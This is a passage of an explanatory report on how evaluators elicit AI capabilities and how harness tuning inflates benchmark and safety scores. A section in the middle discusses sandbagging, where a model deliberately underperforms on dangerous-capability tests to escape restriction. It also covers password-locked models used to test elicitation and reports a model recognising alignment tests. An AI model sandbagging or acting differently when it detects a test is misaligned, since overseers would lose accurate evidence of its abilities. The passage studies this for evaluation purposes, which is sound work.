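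Pimpale and colleagues made separate forecasts for the two levels of effort. For January 2026, they predicted scores of 54% on SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 87% with the best available. Their forecasts for the hacking benchmark Cybench were much closer, at 55% and 66%, which they attributed to how little work anyone had done on Cybench harnesses. If they are right, the known gap on a benchmark partly reflects its popularity, and a small gap on an obscure dangerous-capability test would be poor evidence that m is small.

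But a harness that has had more engineering work does not always score higher. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared those two commercial products with METR's usual, simpler harnesses, ReAct and Triframe. Triframe has copies of the model suggest and rate several possible actions before each step. When METR recalculated the comparisons on many random resamples of the data, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of resamples with Opus 4.5, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5% with GPT-5. Neither difference was statistically significant.

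The transcripts suggest some reasons. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering further help, although there was no user. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan, found at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. People mostly use these products interactively and correct the model as it goes, whereas METR's tasks allow no human input. METR also thinks a few changes, such as a prompt telling the model not to give up early, could have helped moderately. OpenAI asks outside evaluators to run its models in Codex at least once, and METR's result is a good reason not to rely on Codex alone.

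Some of the gap comes from how long a model keeps trying. In a 2026 experiment on optimisation tasks, researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 improve a prompt for a smaller model that wrote poems. A hidden language-model judge scored the poems, and Opus had to work out what the judge liked from the scores, which it could request up to a set limit. When the researchers raised the limit, Opus used more scores but a smaller share of those available.

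Two changes together roughly doubled the final results at every allowance. The first was a prompt telling Opus that the task was learnable and that near-perfect scores were possible, along with general advice on how to search. The second was that each time Opus submitted an answer, the harness closed the session and started a new one with the old files and a written summary. Merely telling Opus to keep working was less effective. In 13 of 15 such runs, it eventually reported that it had run out of useful ideas or already had the best solution, with more than half of the allowance left on average. With GPT-5.5 in place of Opus and an allowance of 1,000 scores, the statement about learnability alone raised the result from 0.133 to 0.412 on the study's normalised scale.

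That statement is partly a hint. Someone with a real problem often doesn't know whether a near-perfect solution exists, so some of this gain would not be available outside an experiment. The handoff reveals nothing about the task, but the researchers tested it on only five judges and one kind of problem. Still, both results suggest that METR's tentative conclusion from 2024 is too optimistic for current models. So does the GAIA study, in which the choice of harness changed Opus 4.7's accuracy by up to 28 points.

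### Token budgets and compaction

The simplest way to elicit more from a model is to let it work for longer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has studied this in detail for hacking, partly using cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that an agent has to take over in many steps. OpenAI reports that when AISI raised the token budget on its ranges from 10 million to 100 million, results improved by up to 59% and were still improving at the highest budget.

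AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the security company Irregular, looked at shorter hacking tasks. It found that recent models could productively use token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allowed. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Older models gained less from the extra budget.

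Success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of points:

success rate ≈ a + b × log₂(tokens)

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is a gain of 25 percentage points over 4.6 doublings of the budget, or about 5.4 points per doubling. If that rate continued, the model would need about 660 million tokens to reach 50%. Testing with a small budget can therefore greatly understate a model's capability, and even a very large budget may not be enough to find its limit.

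A large token budget is of little use if the work does not fit into the model's context. The counting method METR used in 2024 counts the whole prompt again at every step, so a harness that sends 100,000 tokens per step gets about 100 steps out of 10 million tokens. Over hundreds of steps, the record easily outgrows the context. A harness that drops old material may lose a password the agent found an hour earlier, whereas compaction should keep such details in condensed form.

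On OpenAI's own cyber ranges, GPT-5.5 did better in a harness that used compaction as the interaction grew longer. OpenAI concludes that a harness without compaction would under-elicit some models. AISI also gave its agents a compaction tool so that they could use the 50 million tokens. Part of the apparent budget effect may therefore be a harness effect, and AISI says it cannot separate the two precisely. The newer models AISI tested gained more than the older ones in the same type of harness, so the model evidently matters too.

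Larger budgets do not help everywhere. METR raised the budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens, and its preliminary time-horizon estimate barely changed. In the 2024 experiment, success rates had levelled off by 500,000 tokens. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* also found a plateau at some number of tokens for models from every release period it examined. Hacking may be unusual because an agent can often tell whether an attack has worked and keep trying if it hasn't. On many software tasks, the agent cannot see the final tests and may stop as soon as it believes it has finished.

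In later work, AISI reported capability as a curve showing how models' results changed as the budget rose, instead of scoring them at one fixed budget as it had before. It also compared using the budget for one long run with splitting it among several shorter ones.

An evaluator can still have a good reason to choose a small budget. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates time horizons for hacking with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and a simple harness. AISI says that this setup underestimates what the models can do, and that it accepts this to keep results comparable over time. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. GPT-5.5, for example, always solved five of the six longest tasks within the limit, and it solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit. However, newer models benefit more from large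 budgets, so a small fixed limit probably understates how fast capability is growing as well as its current level.

### Uneven effort in METR's time horizons

When evaluators put more work into some models than others, the elicitation gap distorts comparisons between them. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced METR's time horizon and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They acknowledge that good elicitation can make a very large difference. Their engineers spent two to three weeks each developing setups for OpenAI's o1 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the other models got the same harness with at most minor changes. They call their estimates a reasonable lower bound.

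If the extra weeks of work lengthened one model's horizon by half, the model would appear about four months ahead of where it would have been with ordinary effort. On a trend that doubles every 212 days, a factor of 1.5 corresponds to 212 × log₂(1.5), or about 124 days. Kwa and colleagues did not measure the actual effect. They found that o1 lay above the long-run trend, as it would with extra elicitation, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet also lay above it without the extra work. Extra elicitation therefore probably does not fully explain the faster growth they saw in 2024.

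METR (2026) puts the error bars on its horizons at a factor of about two in each direction, larger than the invented 1.5, and wider still for recent models. But much of that uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which moves all the models up or down together, so comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the error bars suggest. Uneven elicitation affects one model at a time, so its effect does not cancel out in these comparisons.

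In Kwa and colleagues' study, more than 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a human expert would have cost. An evaluator could have spent several times as much without exceeding what an employer might reasonably pay.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* now describes a more uniform procedure. METR first tries each model on a small set of development tasks, chooses a harness that suits it and fixes failures unrelated to its ability. It then runs the model six times on each task in a larger, separate set, and checks for exploited flaws and whether the token budget was sufficient. This usually takes at least one to two weeks. Every model now gets some individual attention, but two models may run in different harnesses, so a difference between their time horizons still reflects both the models themselves and how good a setup METR found for each.

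The available tasks also limit what evaluators can measure. METR warns that its estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) adds that capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. The elicitation gap is always small on a nearly solved test, because a model that scores 95% in a default harness can gain at most five points in a better one. Evaluators could mistake that small gap for proof that they had found the model's limit.

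### When elicitation can bound risk

Developers would like to use test results to show that a model cannot do serious harm, which requires an upper bound on what the model can do. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* examines what would justify such a bound. It separates two sources of danger that evaluators often treat together, and each needs its own argument.

The first source is people who try to get dangerous work out of a model by building a harness for it or fine-tuning it. Redwood Research calls the tests for this source human-bounding elicitation. The developer hires a red team to play the attackers and argues, largely by comparing labour and skill, that the team is at least as capable as real attackers. For instance, a red team of 100 full-time contractors probably has more people and more expertise than all the lone terrorists who might try to use the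 model, so if the team fails, they would probably fail too.

The argument weakens as methods improve. No red team can substitute for all the world's machine-learning researchers, any of whom might publish a better harness next year. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can repeat the tests as methods advance, and restrict the model if the results get worse. It can't restrict the model once it releases the weights or someone steals them, so it would have to forecast the improvements.

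The second source of danger is the model itself, which could behave differently in use than in tests because something in its real work triggers behaviour that the tests did not. The most worrying case is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. Redwood Research uses the term "generalization-bounding elicitation" for attempts to set an upper limit on what the model might do in such cases. A skilled red team is no longer enough, because the model might be withholding its ability from the testers.

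One of the two methods Redwood Research considers is to prompt a "helpful-only" version of the model, which the developer has trained to comply with all requests. That training should remove any reluctance that shows up across many tasks, such as a general aversion to causing harm. It might not remove sandbagging that occurs only on a few important tests, so the developer needs separate evidence that such sandbagging is unlikely.

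The other method is to fine-tune the model on the dangerous task. This supports an upper bound only if the model also underperforms during training, the training signal penalises it for doing so, and the training removes the behaviour. Redwood Research gives an example in which a developer has ten dangerous tasks and trains on five. If the test on secret collusion between AI systems is among the other five, training would never have corrected a model that sandbags only on collusion.

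The training signal can fail as well. If developers train a model to imitate human demonstrations, they may teach it strategies worse than its own. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts, so copying the humans could have made them weaker. With reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own successful attempts, a sandbagging model could avoid trying the best strategy, so training would never reward that strategy. Redwood Research thinks overseers could often counter this by suggesting strategies and checking that the model follows them.

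Developers can test an elicitation method by building a model that hides a known ability. In one design, researchers train a model to perform well only when the prompt contains a password, then check whether fine-tuning recovers the ability without the password. Success is encouraging, but real sandbagging might work differently from a trained password. The test also cannot detect abilities beyond those the researchers already know how to bring out.

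When Redwood Research published its analysis, it doubted that the models of the time could sandbag in a targeted way, but there is now more reason to check. OpenAI describes a test by the evaluator Apollo Research in which GPT-5.5 could see that high scores might lead its developers to remove abilities or block its release. It still answered correctly. But in 52% of the samples, its reasoning contained moderate or stronger signs that it recognised an alignment test, compared with none in the control condition. The test therefore found little sign of sandbagging, but GPT-5.5 often recognised that it was being tested, which is one of the conditions for sandbagging.

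### Safety margins and ordinary use

Since none of these arguments is conclusive, evaluators add a margin, the m in the earlier inequality. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR extrapolated its time-horizon trend aggressively over the next six months and asked whether a model at that level would still pose little risk in the areas it examined. METR concluded that further development would be low-risk if the trend held, but it could not rule out a sudden jump. It also relied on OpenAI's statements about elicitation, which outsiders cannot fully check.

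The right size for a margin is hard to determine. METR's 2024 result suggests about 8 points for harness work on a finished model, while the gap in Pimpale and colleagues' example was 29 points. In AISI's illustration, a larger budget alone accounts for a rise from 5% to 30%. A developer that used an 8-point margin could badly underestimate the risk in a field where the larger gaps apply. A margin is more convincing when it comes from the same kind of task, with a recent model and a budget at which performance has levelled off.

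One objection to extensive elicitation is that it measures performance most users will never see. A company that runs a model in a standard product won't build 50 harnesses and keep the best. OpenAI recommends budgets that a capable user would reasonably use, and warns that excessive budgets in safeguard tests could overstate how likely or severe a problem is. AISI's cyber ranges also overstate the danger, because they have no active defenders and the agent starts with access to the network. Developers who restrict a model based on such results alone may deny it to defenders and researchers for little benefit.

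The objection is sound for scores meant to help customers choose a product. It is much weaker for dangerous capabilities, because a single skilled attacker can do the harm and may then share the harness, letting ordinary users get results that once required maximum elicitation. A large token budget can also be realistic. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, an average run cost about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60.

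Irregular proposes a measure that brings the two views closer together. Cost per success is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It usually falls at first as the budget per attempt grows, then rises once the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that would fail anyway. An agent that succeeds in 5% of attempts at $10 each costs $200 per success. That would be cheap for a criminal group if it can tell which attempts worked and the average of 19 failures per success does not alert the target.

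## How tuning on a test inflates the score

Tuning prompts and harnesses can bring out ability that a weak setup hides. But when a team tunes a setup on the same tasks it uses for the reported score, the score can also rise for reasons unrelated to ability. Suppose a coding agent's score climbs from 60% to 68% during tuning. Some of the eight points may be real improvement that would carry over to new tasks of the same kind. Some may come from fitting this particular test, and would reappear on these tasks but not on others. The rest is luck, and would tend to vanish if the team ran the same agent again.

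A rerun and a fresh set of tasks can separate the three. If the tuned agent scores 66% on a second run, about two points were luck. If the original agent scores 60% on new tasks and the tuned one 63%, real improvement accounts for three points and fitting for the other three. (Each of these measurements has its own error, so a careful team would average several runs.)

### The best of many runs

Luck alone can produce a sizable gain. If an agent's true pass rate on a 500-task benchmark is 60%, the standard error of one run is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 500), or about 2.2 percentage points. Suppose a team builds ten setups, all with that same true rate, runs each one once and publishes the highest score. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the published score will be about 3.4 points too high on average. With 50 setups,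 the factor is 2.25 and the excess is about 4.9 points.

This assumes independent errors, as if each setup faced its own random sample of tasks. In practice they all face the same 500. If the sample happens to contain many easy tasks, every setup's score rises together, which does nothing to put one ahead of the others. Only the part of the error that differs between setups can create a false winner. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, the expected excess is

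excess = standard error × √(1 − ρ) × m(k)

where m(k) is the average maximum of k draws from a standard normal distribution. At a correlation of 0.7 the square root is 0.55, and the 3.4 points become about 1.85. That correlation implies that two runs disagree on about 14% of the tasks, a little less than the 18.9% that Kouremetis and colleagues found on repeated hacking puzzles.

Many agent benchmarks are much smaller than 500 tasks. Terminal-Bench 2, for example, has 89, and the excess grows accordingly. These are the expected excesses in percentage points, with a true pass rate of 60% and one run per setup:

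| Setups tried | 500 tasks, independent errors | 500 tasks, correlation 0.7 | 89 tasks, correlation 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 3.4 | 1.8 | 4.4 |
| 50 | 4.9 | 2.7 | 6.4 |
| 100 | 5.5 | 3.0 | 7.1 |

Rerunning the winning setup does not always remove all of the inflation. Two setups can be equally good overall but reliably solve different tasks, and the winner may be the one whose strengths happen to match the tasks in the test. A team can therefore fit a test just by choosing the setup with the best score, without reading any transcripts.

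### Tuning by hand

Most manual tuning starts with transcripts, usually of failed trials. A developer who sees an agent submit a repair without running the project's tests may add an instruction to run them, which should help on other projects too. If the agent set the wrong maximum length for Django's username field, the developer could add a note that the correct length is 254, which would help with only that task. A hint to check length limits in forms falls between the two.

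How far a gain from tuning must carry over depends on what the score is supposed to measure. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of small video games without instructions, distinguishes two kinds of overfitting. In task-specific overfitting, the developer knew the exact games on which the agent is later scored. In domain-specific overfitting, the developer built the agent for games of this type, perhaps by writing strategies into the prompt. Domain-specific tuning may carry over to unseen games in the benchmark, but it would still mislead a reader who takes the score as a sign of general intelligence, which the benchmark is meant to measure.

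Adding new tools can overfit a scaffold to a test in the same way. A parser for one unusual file format helps only on tasks that use that format, while a better file editor should help on almost all tasks.

When a system makes several parallel attempts at a task and submits one, inflation depends more on what picks the attempt than on which tasks are used. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had three models make five attempts at every task in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected version of the benchmark. When the model itself picked the attempt, the average score rose from 68.2% to 72.3%, a gain any user could get by paying for five attempts. When the benchmark's own tests picked it, the average rose from 67.6% to 82.0%. Most of that larger gain came from access to the grader, which an ordinary user would not have.

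### Automated harness search

In 2026 researchers began handing the whole process to agents. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) gives a coding agent the source code, scores and transcripts of every harness tried so far. The agent looks for causes of failure and writes new harnesses, a program runs them on a set of search tasks, and the cycle repeats. A typical search tries about 60 harnesses over 20 rounds.

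In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) began with a harness that had only a command line and revised it over ten rounds. One agent analysed the transcripts, and another edited the prompts, tools and stored notes. The editing agent had to predict which tasks each change would fix, and the system undid changes that the next round's results did not support. Wang and colleagues then tested a version of this method, using separate tasks to search for harness changes and to score the result.

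The three papers differ in how much they held out:

| Search | Tuned on | Scored on | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, text classification | Search tasks from three datasets | Held-out tasks from the same datasets | 7.7 over the best earlier harness |
| The same harness | As above | Nine other datasets | 2.9 over the same rival |
| Lee and colleagues, mathematics | 250 problems | 200 unseen problems | 4.7 over no retrieval, 1.3 over keyword search |
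| Lee and colleagues, Terminal-Bench 2 | 89 tasks | The same 89 tasks | 1.7 over the better starting harness |
| Lin and colleagues, Terminal-Bench 2 | 89 tasks | The same 89 tasks | 7.3 over the starting harness |
| The same harness | As above | 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified | 0.4 over the starting harness |
| Wang and colleagues, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 45 tasks, plus 10 for choosing the winner | 34 other tasks | 0.0 over the starting harness |

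The first three rows show that automated search can find real improvements. In the mathematics experiment, Lee and colleagues selected a harness that looks up solved problems similar to the new one. They selected it using one model, and it also helped four others not used in the search. But plain keyword search already provided most of the benefit. In text classification, the best candidate scored 56.7% on the search tasks, while the selected harness scored 48.6% on the held-out tasks. The eight-point drop isn't a clean measure of inflation, because the two sets may differ in difficulty, but a team without held-out tasks would have had only the higher score to publish.

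Lee and colleagues argue that Terminal-Bench 2 is too small and expensive to split. They checked the winning code for text copied from the tasks, both by eye and with a pattern-matching program. Such a check can catch a stored answer but is less likely to catch a sensible-looking rule that happens to help with two or three of the 89 tasks. Their 1.7-point lead on Claude Opus 4.6 equals about one and a half tasks.

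Lin and colleagues report a larger rise of 7.3 points, from 69.7% to 77.0%, and Zhang and colleagues cite all of it as an effect of the harness. Some of it may be luck, since choosing the best of ten equally good harnesses, with two runs per task and a correlation of 0.7, would add about 3 points on a benchmark of this size. The later results are consistent with this. Lin and colleagues tuned the harness on GPT-5.4 at its high reasoning setting, and it gained only 2.3 points at the medium and extra-high settings, which were not used for selection. They attribute the difference to time and step limits that suited the high setting. Under either explanation, 7.3 points overstates what the harness adds at neighbouring settings.

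Models from three other developers gained 5.1 to 10.1 points with the harness. Luck cannot easily explain these gains, since they came from new runs, but the runs used the same 89 tasks, so the harness may still have been fitted to them. On the new tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the improvement was two tasks out of 500. That gives little support to Lin and colleagues' conclusion that their harness captured general engineering experience. The harness also used 12% fewer tokens on SWE-bench Verified, which would be a practical benefit if the result holds up.

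Most of the gain on Terminal-Bench 2 came from parts other than the system prompt. Adding only the stored notes to the starting harness raised the score by 5.6 points and adding only the tools raised it by 3.3, but adding only the new system prompt lowered it by 2.3. Publishing only the final prompt would therefore have left out the parts that raised the score.

The held-out result from Wang and colleagues is the most direct evidence against automated search on this benchmark. Averaged over three models, the score was 63.2% both before and after the search. But with only 34 tasks and two runs per task, the average gain has a standard error of roughly 2.6 points if runs are correlated as above, so the experiment could have missed a real gain of two or three points. Wang and colleagues also ran half as many rounds as in the earlier study and switched off a component that they say fetches harnesses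 already tuned to the benchmark. Lin and colleagues describe that component as drawing reusable skills from public references.

### From 30% to 100% on ARC-AGI-3

In 2026 NVIDIA announced that its agent system AVO had raised Claude Opus 5's score on ARC-AGI-3 from 30% to 100%. *Claude Opus 5* (2026), published by ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, lists a verified score of 30.16% at the High reasoning setting. With AVO, the model completed all 183 levels of the benchmark's 25 public games.

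However, the two scores come from different tests. ARC Prize verifies scores only on hidden games, and AVO played the public ones. The reasoning settings also differed, and AVO has a persistent memory and a supervisor that steps in when the agent stalls. NVIDIA presents the change as a rise from a baseline in its headline, but warns in the article against treating the gap as a measure of AVO's contribution.

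The scoring rule widens such gaps. For each level, it divides a good human player's action count by the agent's, then squares the result. An agent that finishes a level with twice as many actions as the human gets 25% for it, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. A harness that keeps good notes and prevents repeated exploration could therefore raise the score a lot without helping the agent complete any more levels.

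Because the games are public, a perfect score also proves little by itself. The paper introducing the benchmark describes a harness that scores 100% by replaying human solutions. AVO's model, by contrast, received no rules or goals and had to infer them by playing. But NVIDIA borrowed design principles from VISTA, a harness with an earlier reported perfect score on the same games. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes almost the same result with Opus 5 in another harness, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a self-reported 100.0% for a third system, Tycho. With so many near-perfect scores, a lucky run is an unlikely explanation, but the scores do not show how much would carry over to hidden games.

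It is also unclear which of the two sets is harder. In March 2026, *ARC-AGI-3* described the public games as materially easier than the private ones. In its current testing policy, however, ARC Prize expects scores to be higher on the semi-private set, the hidden games it uses to test leading models, than on the public games. If the current policy is right, AVO was tested on harder games than those used for the 30% figure.

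Gains from a harness can transfer unevenly to unseen games. Before the benchmark's release, researchers built harnesses around three of the public games without seeing the rest. On a variant of one unseen game, TR87, a harness from Duke raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1%. On another, BP35, the model scored 0% with or without the harness. The paper cites these results as evidence that gains from specially engineered harnesses do not transfer to unseen games, but both games were unseen, and the gain on TR87 was very large.

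Hidden games provide stronger evidence. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% in a minimal harness that lets the model carry forward notes. The score was 99.9%, at a lower cost, in a second harness that also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and uses compaction. The second harness's developers could not have fitted it to the hidden games unless some had leaked. A gain of 37 points from a harness can therefore be mostly real, at least within this type of game. AVO's gain may also be mostly real, but NVIDIA has not reported a score on hidden games.

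### Separating tuning from measurement

The standard remedy is to tune on a development set and measure once on a held-out set. *HERO* (2026), a paper on improving programs that write code, applied this to Meta-Harness. It hid the evaluation examples and their answers from the search agent, used a separate pool of examples to choose the winner, and kept the original harness if no candidate beat it.

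A held-out set becomes less reliable with repeated use. If a team tries ten finished harnesses on the held-out tasks and reports the best score, the inflation in the table above returns. To guard against this, ARC Prize tells developers not to use its hidden games as a development tool, and it runs each evaluation once. It also compares public and hidden scores before accepting a community submission. For ARC-AGI-3, the two must be within 15 points of each other. The check is loose, but it would catch a harness that had simply stored solutions to the public games.

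METR has written guidelines for elicitation that go into more detail about which failures an evaluator may fix, and when. They sort failures into three types:

- Spurious failures have an easy fix that would work on almost any task. The harness may cut off the instructions, for example, or the model may refuse a request. Evaluators may repair these even during the final test, by rerunning the task or counting it as a success.
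- Real failures have no obvious fix, such as faulty reasoning about a technical concept. Evaluators should try to reduce them on the development set, but must leave any that remain in the final test.
- Tradeoffs have a fix that helps on some tasks and hurts on others, such as checking every step so carefully that the budget runs out. Evaluators can either repair them in the final test or work on them only in development.

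METR's guidelines treat a much higher score on the development set than on the test set as a warning of overfitting. METR suggests comparing the tuned agent with one less closely fitted to the development tasks. It also asks evaluators to read every final run that fell short of the best possible result and explain the failure, so that a third party can check how they classified it. METR presented the scheme as informed guesswork and had not run a full evaluation under it.

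The guidelines aim to avoid underestimating a dangerous model, so it makes sense that they allow repairs to failures in the final test. The same permission would bias a product launch score in the developer's favour. An evaluator might count a failed run as a success because the fault looked spurious, and might not do the same for a rival's model.

If developers published the number of setups they tried, it would help readers judge how much of a score might be due to luck. Lee and colleagues report 40 candidates for text classification and 109 for mathematics. With that number, the size of the benchmark and an estimate of the correlation, a reader can calculate roughly how much to subtract from the score. The result is only approximate because the formula assumes that every setup is equally good, and luck has less influence on which setup wins when one is clearly better than the rest. Setups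 are also hard to count if developers drop some after a handful of tasks, or if a new version differs from the last by a single sentence.

Pre-registration means publishing the setup, tasks, number of runs and scoring rule before the final runs. Starace did this for the GAIA study. Pre-registration stops a team from running ten versions and deciding afterwards which one counts, but it cannot undo earlier tuning on the same public tasks, so it works best with a held-out set.

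The system built by Lin and colleagues applies the same idea on a small scale, by having its agent predict which tasks will improve or get worse in the next round. About a third of the tasks that the agent expected to fix improved, roughly five times the rate expected from random guesses. But it predicted only 11% of the tasks that got worse. A developer, human or automated, who reads failures and writes fixes may therefore have good reasons for every change and still not notice what the changes break. Testing on separate tasks can show whether the net effect is positive.

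### Tuning as ordinary engineering

Developers can reply that this is ordinary engineering, since nobody deploys a model without a harness and companies adapt their agents to the work at hand. They can also argue that a test that forbids such adaptation measures something no customer will use. The paper introducing ARC-AGI-3 partly agrees. It calls harness research economically valuable and predicts that the best general ideas will be built into models, as happened with step-by-step reasoning, which began as a prompting technique.

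For some problems, choosing the best of many attempts is legitimate. Before ARC-AGI-3, NVIDIA used AVO to speed up a routine for its graphics chips. The agent worked for seven days, explored more than 500 directions and produced 40 versions. The fastest version is the product, so the number of failures before it hardly matters, as long as the timing is accurate. Lee and colleagues use the same reasoning when they call their search on Terminal-Bench 2 a discovery problem, but the comparison is weak because hardly anyone needs the solutions to those 89 exercises. People care about the score because it is supposed to predict how the agent will do on other work, and tuning on the exercises makes it a worse predictor.

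Sometimes the feedback used for tuning is also available in normal use. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite its own notes, skills and tools while it played the public ARC-AGI-3 games. Its average score rose from 43.3% to 77.5% under the same limit of 2,000 actions. The agent adapted to each game separately, so its notes from one game should not be expected to help with the next. But it learned from what happened in the game, as any player would, so the gain reflects a real ability to adapt and should not be subtracted as overfitting.

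OpenAI's work on the same benchmark shows how benchmark-driven tuning can produce a general improvement. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* recounts that its researchers read failed attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Keeping a model's reasoning and using compaction are general methods, not tricks for a particular game. The later result with GPT-6 Astra on hidden games supports this, as does OpenAI's finding that compaction also helped on its cyber ranges. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet said that using different settings for different developers can create a parity problem, but that he accepts this if the settings and cost are clearly reported.

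## How prompts and harnesses change safety scores

Better elicitation brings a capability test closer to its natural target, the best result the model can reach, but tests of how a model behaves have no such target. A chatbot might give dangerous medical advice in 2% of conversations under one system prompt and in 9% under another, and neither figure is the model's true rate. Searching for the lowest and highest rates does not give a true rate either, because one prompt can make a model refuse nearly everything and another can push it to misbehave.

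Evaluators therefore have to pick the setup that fits their question. To predict how much harm a product will do, they should test it in the setup its customers will use. If customers use several, the expected rate is a weighted average:

expected rate = Σ w(H) × r(M, H)

Here r(M, H) is how often model M misbehaves in setup H, and w(H) is the share of use in that setup. To estimate the worst case, evaluators should instead take the highest rate among the setups people might plausibly use.

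Developers have designed some evaluations to match real deployment and others to find a model's worst behavior. OpenAI paused a model built for long tasks after incidents during internal use, then built new tests from the failures it had seen. It wrote in July 2026 that an evaluation should reflect the tasks and run lengths of real deployment. When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, Anthropic wanted to understand the most concerning actions the models might attempt, according to its report as quoted by VentureBeat.

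Good behaviour in one setup does not guarantee good behaviour in another, so a safety score carries over to other setups less well than a proven ability does.

### Six models in four setups

Most published safety scores come from bare models, which receive a question and return an answer. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested whether such scores hold inside a harness, using six models and 2,617 questions from four safety tests. BBQ measures social bias, TruthfulQA measures whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and a third test combines dangerous requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous. The fourth measures sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user's stated opinion.

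The models answered every question in four setups. One was a plain request with no harness. The second was a ReAct loop, and the third added a critic, a second copy of the model that checked the answer for problems and could prompt one revision. The fourth, map-reduce, had the model split the question into parts, answer each part in a separate request and combine the results. After exclusions, 60,112 scored answers remained. The table gives the percentage of safe answers to plain requests, and the change in points in each harness:

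| | Plain request | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6 | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2 | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4 | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9 | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2 | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0 | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |
| All answers | 75.9 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

Gemini's figures exclude sycophancy because an older Gemini model was mistakenly used for those questions. Among the other five models, Opus led by 11.8 points with plain requests but by only 1.8 points with map-reduce.

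The average effects of ReAct and the critic fell within the 2-point margin that Gringras had set in advance. The critic's small average effect combines changes in opposite directions. On BBQ passages that contain the answer to the question, the critic lowered accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9%. On passages where the right response is that the text doesn't say, it raised accuracy from 96.8% to 98.6%. The ReAct result is weak evidence about agents that browse the web or edit files, because the models had only a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search over the question itself, and they called a tool in about a quarter of the runs.

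Map-reduce lowered scores mainly because it dropped the answer options from multiple-choice questions, which appear in three of the four tests. The final request, which combined the results, included the whole question, but the requests for the separate parts usually left out the options. Gringras logged 150 map-reduce runs and found option markers in half of the original questions, but in only 8 of the 423 requests for parts. Without the options, the model answered the parts as open-ended questions and then had to choose an option based on those answers. On TruthfulQA, the share of correct answers fell from 83.5% to 64.2%.

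To check this explanation, Gringras put the options back into every request for 200 of the questions. This recovered 91% of the loss for Opus, 66% for DeepSeek, 63% for Mistral, 40% for GPT-5.2 and none for Llama 4. The estimates are imprecise, and putting the options back also changed the wording of the requests, so the missing options probably explain much of the loss but not all.

A company that runs such questions through this harness would get about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions. But many of those answers count as unsafe only because the model picked the wrong option on a test. The 7.3-point difference is better evidence that the harness is badly designed than that models have become more willing to do harm.

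Even the direction of a change can be hard to interpret, because a harness that makes models more compliant can improve their results on harmless requests and worsen them on dangerous ones. On the refusal test, map-reduce raised the average score by 8.4 points. GPT-5.2 wrongly refused 37.1% of harmless requests, down from 57.1%, but Llama 4 refused only 83.2% of dangerous requests, down from 94.4%.

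### Question format and scoring

The missing options raised the question of how much the format matters by itself. Gringras gave five of the models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. The percentages of safe or correct answers were:

| | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7 | 53.3 | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3 | 85.0 | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3 | 99.2 | +4.8 |
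| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4 | 76.2 | −9.2 |

Changing the question format moved scores by about 5 to 20 points, with the one capability test moving in the opposite direction from the others. It also reversed the ranking on sycophancy, where GPT-5.2 beat Opus 57.1% to 42.1% in multiple choice but lost 75.0% to 60.0% on open-ended questions.

Some of these gaps may come from the grading. A program extracted the multiple-choice answers, whereas a language model judged the open-ended ones and may have been more lenient. The choice of grader also affected the results of an earlier version of the study, which detected refusals by searching for keywords. When Gringras switched to a language-model judge, four of five exploratory findings turned out to be overstated or wrong, and one apparent 14.2-point fall for DeepSeek became a 3.6-point rise.

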